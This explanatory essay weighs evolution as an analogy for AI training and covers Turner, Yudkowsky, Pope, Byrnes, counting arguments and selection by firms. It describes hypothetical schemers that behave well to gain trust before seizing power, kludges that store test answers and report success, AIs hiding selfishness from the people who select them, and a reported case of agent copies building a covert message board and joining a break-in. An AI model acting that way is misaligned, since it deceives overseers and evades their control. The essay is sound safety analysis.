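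In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky also claims that humans stayed roughly in line with fitness long after they became intelligent, and even after they took up farming, but then departed from it during one fast burst of technological change. If AIs follow the same pattern, developers will see good behaviour for years and lose it at about the time the AI becomes dangerous. Yudkowsky's account simplifies the history, since foragers were limiting their families long before modern contraception.

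He has another reason for premise 5, which does not depend on evolution. Training corrects a network's false beliefs about the world because they lead to wrong predictions, but it doesn't correct a wrong goal as long as that goal leads to the right behaviour in training. So he expects an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does.

The human case can support the weak conclusion that a gap between the training measure and the resulting desires is possible, or the strong conclusion that such a gap is likely in AI and likely to be harmful. One clear example is enough to establish the weak conclusion and to refute the claim that training for something automatically produces a mind that wants it.

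One example is thin evidence for "likely". Suppose you have no idea how often processes of this kind leave a gap, so you treat every frequency from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. Then you observe one process, and it leaves a gap. The chance you should now give to a gap in the next process is

$$\frac{1+1}{1+2}=\frac{2}{3}$$

That is worth taking seriously, but it is far from nearly certain, and it assumes that AI training is the same kind of process as evolution.

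The claim that the difference would be harmful needs even more support. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he would gladly accept a powerful AGI that carried out some enormous engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people. An AI could meet that standard and still want something noticeably different from what its developers wanted. To conclude that such a difference would lead to catastrophe, he also needs the claims that the AI will be powerful enough to do as it likes, and that almost any goal would give it a use for the resources people depend on. He argues for both, but neither follows from the example of the human sweet tooth.

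### What one step of training does

A set of course notes, Boston University's *NN I*, compares gradient descent to looking for a valley in foggy mountains, a few steps at a time. If the height of the ground is the measured error $L$ and your position is the full set of parameters $\theta$, each step is

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

where $\nabla L$ lists how steeply the error changes with each parameter, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

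Biologists have a formula that looks much the same. When the breeders' equation is extended to many traits at once, it becomes

$$\Delta\bar{z}=G\beta$$

Here $\Delta\bar{z}$ is the change in the average of each trait over one generation, $\beta$ is how steeply fitness rises with each trait, and $G$ describes how much heritable variation each trait has and which traits vary together. Both formulas describe a short step uphill or downhill that does not depend on what lies beyond it.

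The important difference is $G$. Selection can't act on a trait that doesn't vary genetically, however much fitness would gain. This was the obstacle to evolving a desire for a concept that none of our ancestors had. Gradient descent doesn't need a varied population, because it calculates a slope for every parameter and can change them all at once. But it has a related limitation. If nothing in the network responds to a concept, a small step usually can't both build a detector for it and connect that detector to behaviour, so the slope in that direction will be close to zero.

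In reinforcement learning, the algorithm has a score instead of a measured error. The simplest way to train on a score is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla\log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

$J$ is the average reward the network earns, and $\tau$ is the record of one attempt at a task, made up of situations $s_t$ and the network's actions $a_t$. $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the network would take that action in that situation, and $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ is the change in the parameters that would make the action more likely. The algorithm multiplies that change by $R(\tau)$, the total reward for the attempt, so every action in the attempt becomes more likely in proportion to that reward.

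Suppose a robot has one parameter, $\theta$, and picks up a piece of rubbish with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. It starts at $\theta=0$, so the probability is 50%, and it picks the rubbish up. The slope of the log-probability of that action with respect to $\theta$ is 0.5 at $\theta=0$, so with a step size of 1, the update to $\theta$ is half the reward.

| Reward | New value of θ | Chance of picking up rubbish next time |
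|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.5 | 38% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 2 | 1 | 73% |

In this simple set-up, the reward only determines how far the parameter moves. The robot's cameras don't show it the reward value, and the formula doesn't require the robot to represent reward, let alone want it.

### Reward is not the optimization target

In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Turner, who publishes as TurnTrout, built on this to argue that reinforcement learning would not usually produce a reward optimizer, a system that reliably chooses reward without the task done over the task done without reward. He thought many researchers took it for granted that an intelligent system trained this way would try to get as much reward as possible.

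In one of his examples, a person goes for pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in her brain, and the reward strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. Those were mostly thoughts like "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to see everyone", so she becomes someone who likes pizza and evenings with friends. If she had instead been thinking about how strongly the pizza would activate her reward circuitry, the same process would have made her a little more of a reward-seeker.

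Turner applies the same reasoning to a robot that gets reward when a human presses a button, which the human does whenever the robot puts rubbish in the bin. He asks why the robot would want to seize the button once it works out what the button does. Its training has strengthened computations about rubbish, and a robot that cares about rubbish can foresee that pressing the button would turn it into one that presses buttons and leaves rubbish on the floor.

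Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing systems that want high reward, just as evolution selected for fitness without producing animals that want fitness. He adds that selection for reward is equally selection for anything that always accompanies reward. He therefore relies on the weak conclusion that selecting for something need not produce a desire for it, although he lists the passage about evolution in *AGI Ruin* among those he disagrees with. He thinks developers should ask which computations their rewards will strengthen instead of looking for a reward that would be safe to maximise.

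Some theorems seem to contradict Turner, because they guarantee that certain learning algorithms will end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner replies that the guarantees need conditions that don't hold outside small problems. The theorems typically assume that the learner tries everything, but a robot that did so would soon destroy itself. If the conditions held for people, and cocaine on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, you would eventually learn to go there and take it.

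*When Is Reward Ever the Optimization Target?* raises a more serious objection, arguing that the claim fails even for policy gradients because of meta-learning, where training produces a network that itself learns. Suppose a network plays thousands of short games and can see its score. The rules differ from game to game, so a habit of collecting red objects raises the score in only a few of them, while a habit of finding out what raises the score and then doing it works in all of them, and every game strengthens it. Turner's essay had allowed that a broad mix of tasks might reinforce thinking about reward, but he pointed out that the same training would select just as strongly for systems that simply do the rewarded activities.

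In 2022, Turner argued that a system early in its reinforcement learning wouldn't know about reward, so it would develop other goals first, much as people love their friends long before they learn about dopamine. But developers first train a language model to predict enormous amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. By the time reinforcement learning starts, the model has read about reward and about AIs that seek it, so it may already have thoughts about seeking reward that training can strengthen. In a later essay, Turner withdrew his argument and said he considered reward-seeking more likely than he had in 2022.

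He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer by itself. He has said that a published result would prove him wrong if a system trained in the usual way chose reward over finishing the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and also tried to interfere with the reward signal. Reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, isn't enough. A model that passes a programming test by copying the expected answers into its code may want reward, want to pass tests, or have picked up a habit that worked.

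### How much gets through

Whatever desires gradient descent produces, it has a much more direct way of producing them than natural selection did. The main differences are these:

| | Natural selection | Gradient training |
|---|---|---|
| What it alters | A genome, from which a brain grows and then learns | Every parameter of the network |
| Information per update | A few bits per generation | A slope for each of billions of parameters, for every batch of data |
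| Control of the surroundings | Nobody's | The developers', within limits |
| Target concept in the learner | Absent, if the target is inclusive fitness | Often present after pretraining |

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the first two rows in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book. Natural selection could pass on only what fit in a small genome. In practice, they say, gradient descent can learn more from a thousand batches of text than natural selection encodes in genes over a thousand generations.

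They think this makes things worse. Our ancestors did better if they looked like good friends. A genome has no room for a complete guide to faking friendship, and people had to seem honest in many situations before they were clever enough to work out when a lie was safe. It was simpler for evolution to produce people who really did care about their friends. Gradient descent has room for a huge number of separate conversational patterns, so it can produce friendly talk without producing a model that cares.

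This argument depends on how strongly gradient descent favours simple solutions. Yudkowsky and Soares say that it has some bias towards them, though a weaker one than natural selection has. *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist called Simplicia and a pessimist called Doomimir, treats the bias as more important. Simplicia mentions the view that neural networks work on new data only because most parameter settings give simple functions. If that view is right, caring about people might still be the simplest way to behave well towards them in a very wide range of situations. But predicting what an examiner will like might be the simplest way instead, and nobody has shown which is simpler for a network.

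### Two features that always coincide

A network with two weights is enough to show what direct access can't do. Suppose it has to rate how tidy a room is, and it receives two numbers. One is $s$, which is 1 if the room is tidy and 0 if it is a mess. The other is $3s$, which reflects how tidy the room looks in a photograph. In training the photographs are always accurate, and the second number is three times as large only because of how the network happens to encode pictures. The correct rating is $s$. The network's rating is

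$$\hat{y}=w_1 s+w_2(3s)$$

and both weights start at zero. If the measured error is half the squared difference between $\hat{y}$ and $s$, then for a tidy room the gradient step is

$$\Delta w_1=-\eta\,(w_1+3w_2-1),\qquad \Delta w_2=-3\eta\,(w_1+3w_2-1)$$

The second weight moves three times as far as the first, because the second number is three times as large. With $\eta=0.05$, the weights go to (0.05, 0.15) after one step and (0.075, 0.225) after two. The rating rises from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75, so its distance from the correct value halves at every step. The weights approach (0.1, 0.3), where the rating is correct.

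At that point the tidiness of the room contributes 0.1 to the rating and the photograph contributes $0.3\times3=0.9$. The photograph, the larger input, accounts for 90% of the rating, although both features were equally reliable throughout training. The network will later rate a messy room 0.9 if the photograph makes it look tidy, and a tidy room 0.1 if the photograph makes it look messy.

Any pair of weights with $w_1+3w_2=1$ would have worked equally well in training. The pair (1, 0) responds only to the room, and (0, 1/3) only to the photograph. Gradient descent calculated the exact slope for each weight, but the data contained no information about which feature mattered. Natural selection couldn't separate the two pairs either, since two animals with those weights would behave identically and leave the same number of offspring. So the amount of information in an update is a poor guide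 to how well training can direct a network's desires, because none of that information may depend on the distinction the developers care about.

The example also shows that the starting point can help. If earlier training had left the weights at (0.5, 0), the same procedure would have ended at (0.55, 0.15), and the room itself would account for 55% of the rating. If the weights had started at (1, 0), the error would already have been zero, and training would not have changed them.

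The other is better data. If we add one messy room with a flattering photograph, with inputs (0, 3) and a correct rating of 0, only the weights (1, 0) fit both examples. Gradient descent will converge to them, but slowly. Starting from (0.1, 0.3), with the same step size and both examples in every step, the first weight needs about 90 steps to reach 0.9. The original training needed only four steps to bring the rating within 0.1 of the correct value.

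### Choosing the examples

Evolution could never deliberately add an example like the flattering photograph. Breeders can do this a little, and AI developers can do it a great deal. Simplicia argues in *The Standard Analogy* that fitness was a sparse signal, which reflected how many offspring an animal left but contained no information about how it should have lived. Developers can supply as much detail as they like, down to the response they want for each of billions of inputs, and each detail rules out some of the desires that would otherwise fit.

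*AGI Ruin* argues that the examples that would distinguish a trustworthy AI from a dangerous one may be situations in which the AI could really take control, and nobody can safely test an untrustworthy AI in those. It adds that developers can construct a pretend version, but a clever enough AI might recognise it.

The human raters who label the examples also make mistakes, many of them systematic. Suppose the raters in the tidy-room case judge from the photograph. They will give the messy room with the flattering photograph a 1 instead of a 0. The only weights that fit are then (0, 1/3), so the extra example reduces the weight on the room itself to zero. More data of this kind makes the problem worse, even though the measured error still falls to zero.

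These limits are more serious for some desires than for others. Developers can probably find many situations in which helping a user and pleasing the user call for different answers, and careful raters can tell which answer is which. Developers would find it much harder to build a convincing test of what an AI would do if no human could ever stop it.

### Knowing a concept and caring about it

Our ancestors lacked the concept of inclusive fitness, but a language model is trained on many descriptions of kindness, honesty and what people want from an assistant. It could hardly predict text well without some grasp of these concepts. In the two-weight example's terms, pretraining may start the network close to a good solution. In that respect, training a language model to be kind should be easier than breeding an ape to want inclusive fitness.

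Yudkowsky and Soares reply that predicting people doesn't require being like them. A model can learn what drunk people say without getting drunk, and in their view it can learn what good friends say without becoming a friend. This is right, but it shows only that understanding isn't sufficient for caring. Critics of the evolution argument can accept that and still say that understanding removes one of the obstacles evolution faced. Removing that obstacle may not be enough, since our ancestors had the concept of grandchildren and still didn't come to want them above everything else.

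*AGI Ruin* makes the broader claim that there is no known way to point a network's goals at particular things in the world, rather than at its inputs and rewards. Humans did come to care about some things outside their heads, but Yudkowsky regards that as a chance outcome rather than a repeatable method. Pretraining doesn't refute this claim, but it probably does give the network a representation of kindness that training could strengthen, alongside representations of reward, approval and many things nobody would want an AI to care about.

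### Evolution as training, or evolution as engineering

So far the comparison has taken evolution to correspond to training. Byrnes and Pope think this pairs up the wrong things.

In *Against Evolution as an Analogy for How Humans Will Create AGI*, written when GPT-3 was a recent language model, Byrnes says that the usual comparison has three parts. An outer algorithm searches for an inner one. The outer algorithm does most of the design work, while the programmers look at the result and wonder how it functions. And the inner algorithm is the AGI on its own, in the same way that a person can answer a hard question without first having to produce a few generations of descendants. He doubted that all three would be true of AGI, and proposed a different comparison:

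| In nature | If evolution is like training | If evolution is like engineering (Byrnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Gradient descent | The engineers who write the code |
| The genome | No close match | The code for the learning algorithm and the reward |
| Learning during a lifetime | What the finished AI learns in use | Training |
| An adult human | The finished AI in use | The trained network |

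Byrnes's main reason is historical. People who wanted to fly studied birds and aerodynamics and built a machine, rather than running a simulated evolution of wings. Likewise, people invented all the well-known learning algorithms, and he expected people to invent the one that leads to AGI. Automatic search is best at finding programs that need little compute to run but are very complicated, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, need a lot of compute and rest on a few general principles.

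Byrnes conceded that GPT-3 was an exception, because the early layers of the trained network learn things, in a loose sense, that the later layers then apply. He thought this kind of learning would not be enough for AGI. Language models have since become far more capable, so the exception now looks more important. Byrnes expected very difficult inner alignment problems on either route and said he had no idea which would be safer.

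Pope uses the same pairing to attack the argument's conclusion. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) says that modern humans are not an example of a system trained in one environment and then used in another. A person who loves ice cream grew up eating it, and she learned to want it because it activated her reward circuitry. Her ancestors on the savannah went through a different training run, with different data. To find a human case of distribution shift, one would have to take an adult forager to a modern city and see what he wanted before he had tasted anything there.

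Pope is right about ice cream, so changes in human behaviour over 10,000 years don't measure how far a finished network's behaviour will drift in new situations. But people's inborn rewards stayed nearly the same while their surroundings changed, and they learned different desires. A developer who keeps the same reward function but changes the tasks may likewise be surprised by the desires a network learns. Many AIs may also keep learning after release, and modern humans are a fair comparison for them however one pairs human evolution and learning with AI training.

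The "sharp left turn" in Pope's title is the idea that an AI's abilities will suddenly increase while the methods that kept it under control stop working, as human abilities suddenly outpaced evolution. Pope thinks this happened to humans for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. For most of history, almost everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Then culture let people pass on some of what they learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, human knowledge would have grown about 100,000 times as fast as evolution could improve the genome.

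Pope argues that AI developers have no such reserve to release because they already use most of their computing to train the network and little to search for better learning algorithms. To repeat evolution's failure, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose objective doesn't mention human values, give it billions of times as much optimisation as the outer process, and then let it run without supervision. He compares evolution to a car company that uses landmines as hubcaps, and other car makers can learn nothing from its explosions.

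*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* observes that Pope doesn't claim evolution as evidence that AI will be safe. He thinks it is evidence for neither side. His conditions also describe training as he knew it in 2023. A model that reasons at great length on a hard problem, keeps notes, and passes them to other copies of itself learns a good deal without supervision from any gradient step. That learning still isn't billions of times the amount that went into its training, but his third condition no longer sounds absurd.

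Some people who accept the comparison between training and a human lifetime still expect trouble. They ask us to imagine that an engineer designed humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to have many descendants. She gives them a learning algorithm and sensible rewards, such as pain for injuries and pleasure for sweet food and exploration. She tests them on the savannah, fixes what she can, and then leaves. Although she designed them intelligently and carefully, she would still be astonished by soft drinks, astrology, and people who satisfy their urge to explore by playing video games indoors. On this view, developers are better placed than evolution but can still be surprised once their creations start inventing things.

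The pairings aren't exclusive. A reply in the discussion *natural selection vs gradient descent* suggests treating evolution as a search over the settings of a learning algorithm, culture as a search over the data that people learn from, and individual learning as a search driven by sensory input. AI development has something like all three, with companies abandoning training methods that work badly. Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a general pattern in which a slow process based on real outcomes, such as bankruptcy or death, corrects a fast but fallible one. For example, a company whose chatbot insults its customers will change how it trains the next one. This slow correction works for failures that a company or a civilisation can survive, but Yudkowsky mainly fears a failure that leaves nobody to make the correction.

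### Do the differences affect the moral?

Defenders of the argument have heard most of these objections. *AGI Ruin* predicts that readers will say gradient descent has less of an information bottleneck, and accuses them of giving great weight to other evidence while ignoring the one observed case of an outer process producing general intelligence. Doomimir admits that the two processes differ, but says "I don't think the differences are relevant to the morals I draw."

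He is right about the weak conclusion. It depends on a feature the two processes share: both shape a mind according to its behaviour in a limited range of situations. The tidy-room network has no genome, bottleneck or childhood, yet there is still a gap between what its designers wanted and what it responds to. The weak conclusion no longer needs support from evolution. Simplicia accepts it immediately and says that the opposite view sounds like "a really dumb idea".

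Whether the strong conclusion holds depends mostly on the differences. The size and direction of any gap between the training target and the learned values depend on where training starts, what the examples distinguish and how accurately people label them. Evolution was an extreme case on each, because the learner had no concept of the target, no one chose the examples, and no one noticed when a proxy stopped working. Human indifference to fitness is therefore weak evidence of how large a gap to expect from a process that does better on all three. But the gap could still be large, because developers may be unable to test some of what matters most about an AI's motives.

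Doomimir agrees that training can shape what a network does in new cases. If you search for the shortest program that does a certain kind of arithmetic correctly on all numbers up to some enormous limit, he expects it to work above the limit too. But he thinks this is a fact about one combination of data, test and search method, and doesn't justify trusting training in general. Simplicia agrees, and thinks people can learn enough such facts to choose their training well. She points out that aliens who watched our ancestors could have predicted that civilised humans would care about sex, sugar and fun. Doomimir replies that competent aliens could also predict what today's language models will end up caring about, and that it will be things we have no words for.

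They also disagree about how accurate the result has to be. Doomimir suggests that human survival might require developers to get 100 bits of information into an AI's goals, which would mean picking out about one possibility in $10^{30}$. He thinks current methods may supply a few bits. Simplicia doubts that the target is so small, and thinks an approximation to human values might keep much of what makes the future worth having.

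The number is less discouraging than it looks, because a hundred yes-or-no answers can carry 100 bits if each one rules out half of the remaining possibilities, and developers train their models on far more examples than that. The hard part is finding the right questions and answering them correctly. In the tidy-room case, a million accurate photographs would not have changed the network's two weights, but a single misleading one, correctly labelled, would have.

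## Predicting an AI's motives from what its training rewards

The tidy-room network had only two weights, so it was easy to describe every pair that fitted its training data. A large language model has billions of parameters, and nobody can list all the motives that would fit its training. The behavioural selection model, which its author clarified in 2026, is a rougher method of working out, from what training rewards, which kinds of motive would lead an AI to earn those rewards.

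### Which motives training keeps

The model is about cognitive patterns, meaning computations inside an AI that influence its actions. A habit of checking code twice is one, and so is a desire for praise. Training strengthens or weakens a pattern according to the results of the actions it contributed to. The author draws these results as a graph, with arrows from causes to effects. For an AI that is learning to program, one path through the graph might be:

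1. The AI writes some code.
2. The code passes the tests.
3. The grading software gives it a high score.
4. Training strengthens the patterns that produced the code.
5. Those patterns go on influencing the AI in deployment, when customers are using it.

The model predicts that the patterns with the most influence at step 5 will be those whose actions in training did the most to bring about step 5. A pattern can do this without aiming at step 5, just as a taste for fruit spread through our ancestors without anyone trying to spread it.

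The author names three kinds of motive that would do well. A fitness-seeker wants step 5, or something shortly before it such as the high score, for its own sake. A schemer has some other long-term goal, which could be almost anything, and wants influence in deployment to help it reach that goal. A kludge is a bundle of desires for things that tended to lead to high scores, such as code that passes its tests and flattered users.

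Human desires are mostly a kludge in this sense. The schemer's motives are more like those of the clever person in Christiano's imagined breeding programme, who acts friendly so that the breeders will let her have children.

### One coding task, three motives

Training might include many tasks like speeding up a slow delivery-route planner without making the routes worse. Automated tests then score the result. Usually the AI can do the job properly. Occasionally it can't, but it can write code that recognises the test cases and returns stored answers.

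The table covers three AIs, one with each kind of motive. The schemer's long-term goal is to find as many large prime numbers as possible over the next thousand years.

| Situation | Fitness-seeker | Schemer | Kludge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, and a proper solution is within reach | Writes it to get the score | Writes it so that training will keep its goal | Writes it because it likes passing tests |
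| Training, and only the shortcut works | Takes the shortcut | Takes the shortcut | Takes the shortcut |
| Deployment, with a customer whose tests are poor | Does whatever it thinks a grader would score highly | Does good work to earn trust | Stores the answers and reports success |
| Deployment, with access to the system that will train its successor | May try to raise its own scores | May try to give the successor its own goal | Probably does nothing unusual |

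All three get the same scores in training, both for honest work and for shortcuts. In deployment, the schemer may well serve the customer best and the kludge worst, at least until the schemer has a chance to take power. A developer who judged them by their everyday work could easily prefer the schemer, which is the most dangerous of the three.

As Turner pointed out, reward hacking doesn't prove that a model wants reward. The behavioural selection model treats a capable AI that takes shortcuts because it wants reward as much more worrying than one that has only picked up a liking for certain shortcuts. An AI that wanted reward would have a reason to invent new ways of getting it, while one that only liked certain shortcuts would be unlikely to carry out a complicated plan unlike anything in its training.

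### What could break the tie

Bayes' rule describes the developer's difficulty. For any two motives $A$ and $B$,

$$\frac{P(A\mid \text{record})}{P(B\mid \text{record})}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(\text{record}\mid A)}{P(\text{record}\mid B)}$$

where the record is everything the AI did in training. If both motives would have produced the same record, the last fraction is 1, and the developer should keep whatever odds she started with.

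Motives tie exactly only if there is one best way to behave in training and every motive leads the AI to find it. Real AIs make mistakes, and small differences in how often they fail add up. If thinking about prime numbers made the schemer fail one task in 100, a record of 1,000 tasks without a failure would raise the odds against the schemer by a factor of about 23,000. But training changes one network a little at a time instead of choosing among finished ones, so it might correct the schemer's coding mistakes and leave its goal alone.

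Some of these motives may also be more likely because they are simpler. "Get a high score" is a short goal, while a kludge may need a long list of likes and dislikes. The schemer's goal can be short too, but on each task the schemer has to work out that good behaviour now will serve that goal later, while a kludge can act without that reasoning. We don't yet know which of these motives is simplest for a neural network.

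Pretraining also affects which motives later training is likely to produce. Some researchers think that later training mostly selects and refines a character the model has already learned from text. If they are right, the likely motives are those of characters in human writing, which are seldom as single-minded as the motives in the table.

The order in which an AI develops its motives may favour the kludge. If a liking for passing tests develops first and already earns the maximum reward, training has no error left to correct. But training on a wide variety of tasks could still favour the fitness-seeker, as with the network that learns to raise its score in thousands of different games.

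In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) tested how long early lessons last in small networks that chose between completing a task and following a rule. The networks first spent 20,000 rounds with simulated humans, about 139 in each of 144 situations. In 60 of those situations, the humans never rewarded breaking the rule. The networks then spent 3,000 rounds, about 21 in each situation, where only completing the task earned a reward.

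A network that kept retraining on its whole history was breaking the rule 12% of the time by the end. One that learned only from the latest round was breaking it more than 97% of the time after three or four task-only rounds per situation. Brennan and colleagues also reversed the order, starting with 2,000 task-only rounds. The network with the full history was still breaking the rule about 10% of the time after 20,000 rounds with the humans, while the latest-round network fell below 10% within about 30 rounds.

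So early lessons, good or bad, can last if training keeps returning to them. But each of these networks only produced a single probability and can hardly be said to have had motives.

### Counting the goals that fit

If the training record doesn't show which motive an AI has, one might try counting the possible motives. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of this argument: if a space of possibilities contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X.

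The AI-safety researcher Joe Carlsmith set out a version of this argument in a report on scheming. An AI that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to score well, whereas a schemer could score well with almost any long-term goal. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers that score well, so other things equal, training should produce a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility should be taken seriously unless someone can explain why training would avoid it.

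Belrose and Pope reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. They take a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. The number of ways to answer every problem while getting those 992 right has about 430 million digits, and almost all of those ways give wrong answers to nearly every other problem. Yet the trained network could solve addition problems it hadn't seen.

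Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that the bad networks exist by deliberately training some to do well on the training examples and badly on new ones. These networks scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would give 50%, and their parameters were often close to those of good networks. Ordinary training that started in the same region reached 98.5%.

Belrose and Pope conclude that we can't treat every possible result of training as equally likely. If we did, the estimated chance of scheming would depend on how we divided up the possibilities. For example, dividing them into "it schemes" and "it doesn't" would give 50%. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

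Byrnes answered that a better version of the argument counts settings of the network instead of the functions those settings produce. In a toy network with 20 bits of settings, a simple function might need only 8 bits to specify. The other 12 can be anything, so 4,096 combinations produce that function. Only four combinations produce a function that needs 18 bits. Counting this way favours simple functions, so it doesn't predict that networks will fail at addition. But Byrnes thinks it still favours unintended goals, because helpfulness is only one of a very large number of possible goals.

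A little arithmetic shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose there are 1,000 long-term goals a schemer could have, each as simple to specify as helpfulness, and that scheming takes $k$ extra bits of machinery for planning and deception. The odds of a schemer against a helpful AI are then

$$1{,}000\times 2^{-k}$$

If $k$ is 0, the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of the schemer. At 10 they are about even, and at 20 they are about 1,000 to 1 against it.

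Belrose and Pope in effect think $k$ is large. They argue that neural networks behave like collections of shallower networks, which are badly suited to long chains of reasoning. Networks also tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, but a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it can get away with misbehaving. Byrnes agrees that deception takes more computation than honesty. But he is asking about AIs powerful enough to be dangerous, which could plan and deceive whatever their goals, so for them $k$ should be close to zero. He accepts that if an AI can't scheme in this way, counting arguments provide negligible evidence of doom.

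The point about shallow networks has weakened since 2024, because models now reason at length in writing before they act. Nobody has measured $k$, so neither 0.1% nor near-certainty is justified.

The comparison with addition also has a limit. A network that has only memorised its examples will fail on new problems of the same kind, so developers find out quickly. But all three AIs in the route-planning example would do equally well on new coding tasks like the old ones. Success on such tasks refutes the argument from sheer numbers, but developers cannot tell from it which motive produced the success.

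Belrose and Pope doubt that there is always a fact about which goal a network has. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who pointed out that selection can't favour a frog that snaps at flies over one that snaps at small black dots, because both catch the same flies. Fodor took this as a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope think it shows that goals are only rough summaries of behaviour, and that training just has to produce the right behaviour in the situations an AI is likely to meet.

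But someone could tell the two frogs apart by flicking black pellets at them. Belrose and Pope themselves accept that systems with different goals must behave differently in some possible situation, which is all the behavioural selection model requires. Developers of a powerful AI also have to care about unlikely situations if a mistake in one could be disastrous.

### What the model leaves out

The paper on the behavioural selection model calls the model useful for the short to medium term, but concedes that it may omit the main cause of an AI's motives, the AI's own reflection. People sometimes give up an ambition when they think about where it came from, or extend their concern for a pet to all animals. An AI that thought about its aims might also change them, and a graph of what training rewarded wouldn't predict the result.

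The model also leaves out culture. Nobody could have predicted vegetarianism or a passion for chess from what helped foragers reproduce. The author expects culture to explain a large part of AI motives too, once AIs can stay coherent for long enough. He or she thinks better memory, continued learning and communication between copies would make this happen sooner.

Some of that communication has already happened. Brennan and colleagues describe how, in the summer of 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on security tasks turned a shared software registry into a message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later took part in a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. This shows how copies can influence one another in ways their developers didn't plan, though it isn't yet a culture that passes motives down.

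The author also concedes that the model ignores many of the specific ways a motive can arise. It describes which motives would do well under a given kind of training, but those motives may never appear.

### Selection by customers and firms

Selection continues after training ends. Customers choose between AI products, and firms copy the designs that sell and drop the rest. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that this competition is enough to produce natural selection, because AIs vary, pass on their traits and differ in how widely they spread.

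Hendrycks expects selection pressure to favour selfish AIs, by which he means AIs that deceive, seek power and have little concern for people. In one of his examples, some companies tell their AI never to break the law, and others tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. The second kind of AI has more options, so it will generally do better. Competition also pushes firms to cut back human checks that seem unnecessary. He therefore thinks it won't be enough for some developers to build considerate AIs, because less considerate AIs will outcompete them.

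In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AIs meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but deny that this makes them selfish, because dogs bred to be gentle also meet those conditions. Blind selection tends to produce selfish animals, but humans still decide which AIs to copy, and they can reject those that show signs of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich call this domestication. They don't claim that domestication makes AIs safe, since an army could deliberately breed lethal ones.

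Boudry and Friederich also argue that competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete partly on safety, and the security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards. But a plane crash is easy to notice, and engineers know much more about how a reactor can fail than about how an AI can. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge this gap in knowledge, but they don't think it makes selection blind.

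Boudry and Friederich's reply is weakest on deception. An AI that understood what people were selecting for could hide its selfishness, as Hendrycks also notes. They answer that such an AI would have to be selfish already, so selection among AIs can't be what made it selfish. That is a fair answer to Hendrycks, but the schemer in the coding example got its goal in training, before any customer had seen it, and customers would keep choosing it because it did good work.

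Brennan and colleagues give a mathematical account of what this kind of selection favours. In their model, many copies of an AI face the same choice in each generation, between finishing a task and following a rule. Only the copies that made the rewarded choice leave successors, $m$ each. If finishing the task is the rewarded choice in a share $p$ of generations, and a share $f$ of the copies choose it, the long-run growth rate is

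$$\ln m+p\ln f+(1-p)\ln(1-f)$$

This is highest when $f=p$. One way to picture $p=0.8$ is that customers object to rule-breaking but find out about it in only one generation out of five. The rest of the time they keep the copies that finished the job and drop the others. With $m=2$, the results are as follows:

| Share of copies that break the rule to finish the task | Chance that a given copy makes the rewarded choice | Growth per generation |
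|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | None |
| 80% | 68% | 21% |
| 95% | 77% | 5% |
| 100% | 80% | The line dies out, after five generations on average |

An AI that always breaks the rule does best as an individual, but its whole line disappears the first time customers find out. This protects against rule-breaking only if customers judge all the copies together. If each customer judged only her own copy, and still caught one breach in five, the line that always broke the rule would grow fastest. If customers never rewarded a breach, the most successful line would never break the rule.

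The model therefore supports Boudry and Friederich's claim that selection by humans needn't favour selfishness. It also supports part of Hendrycks's worry, because selection favours what people actually reward, including breaches they would have punished had they noticed. Brennan and colleagues say their model doesn't cover AIs that manipulate the people judging them, which would make undetected breaches more common.

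Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection could well make AIs selfish and dangerous if they began to copy themselves and compete for resources without human supervision, as feral animals do. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that humans will decide, at least at first, which lines of AI get computing power, but in its model the AIs determine what their successors are like.

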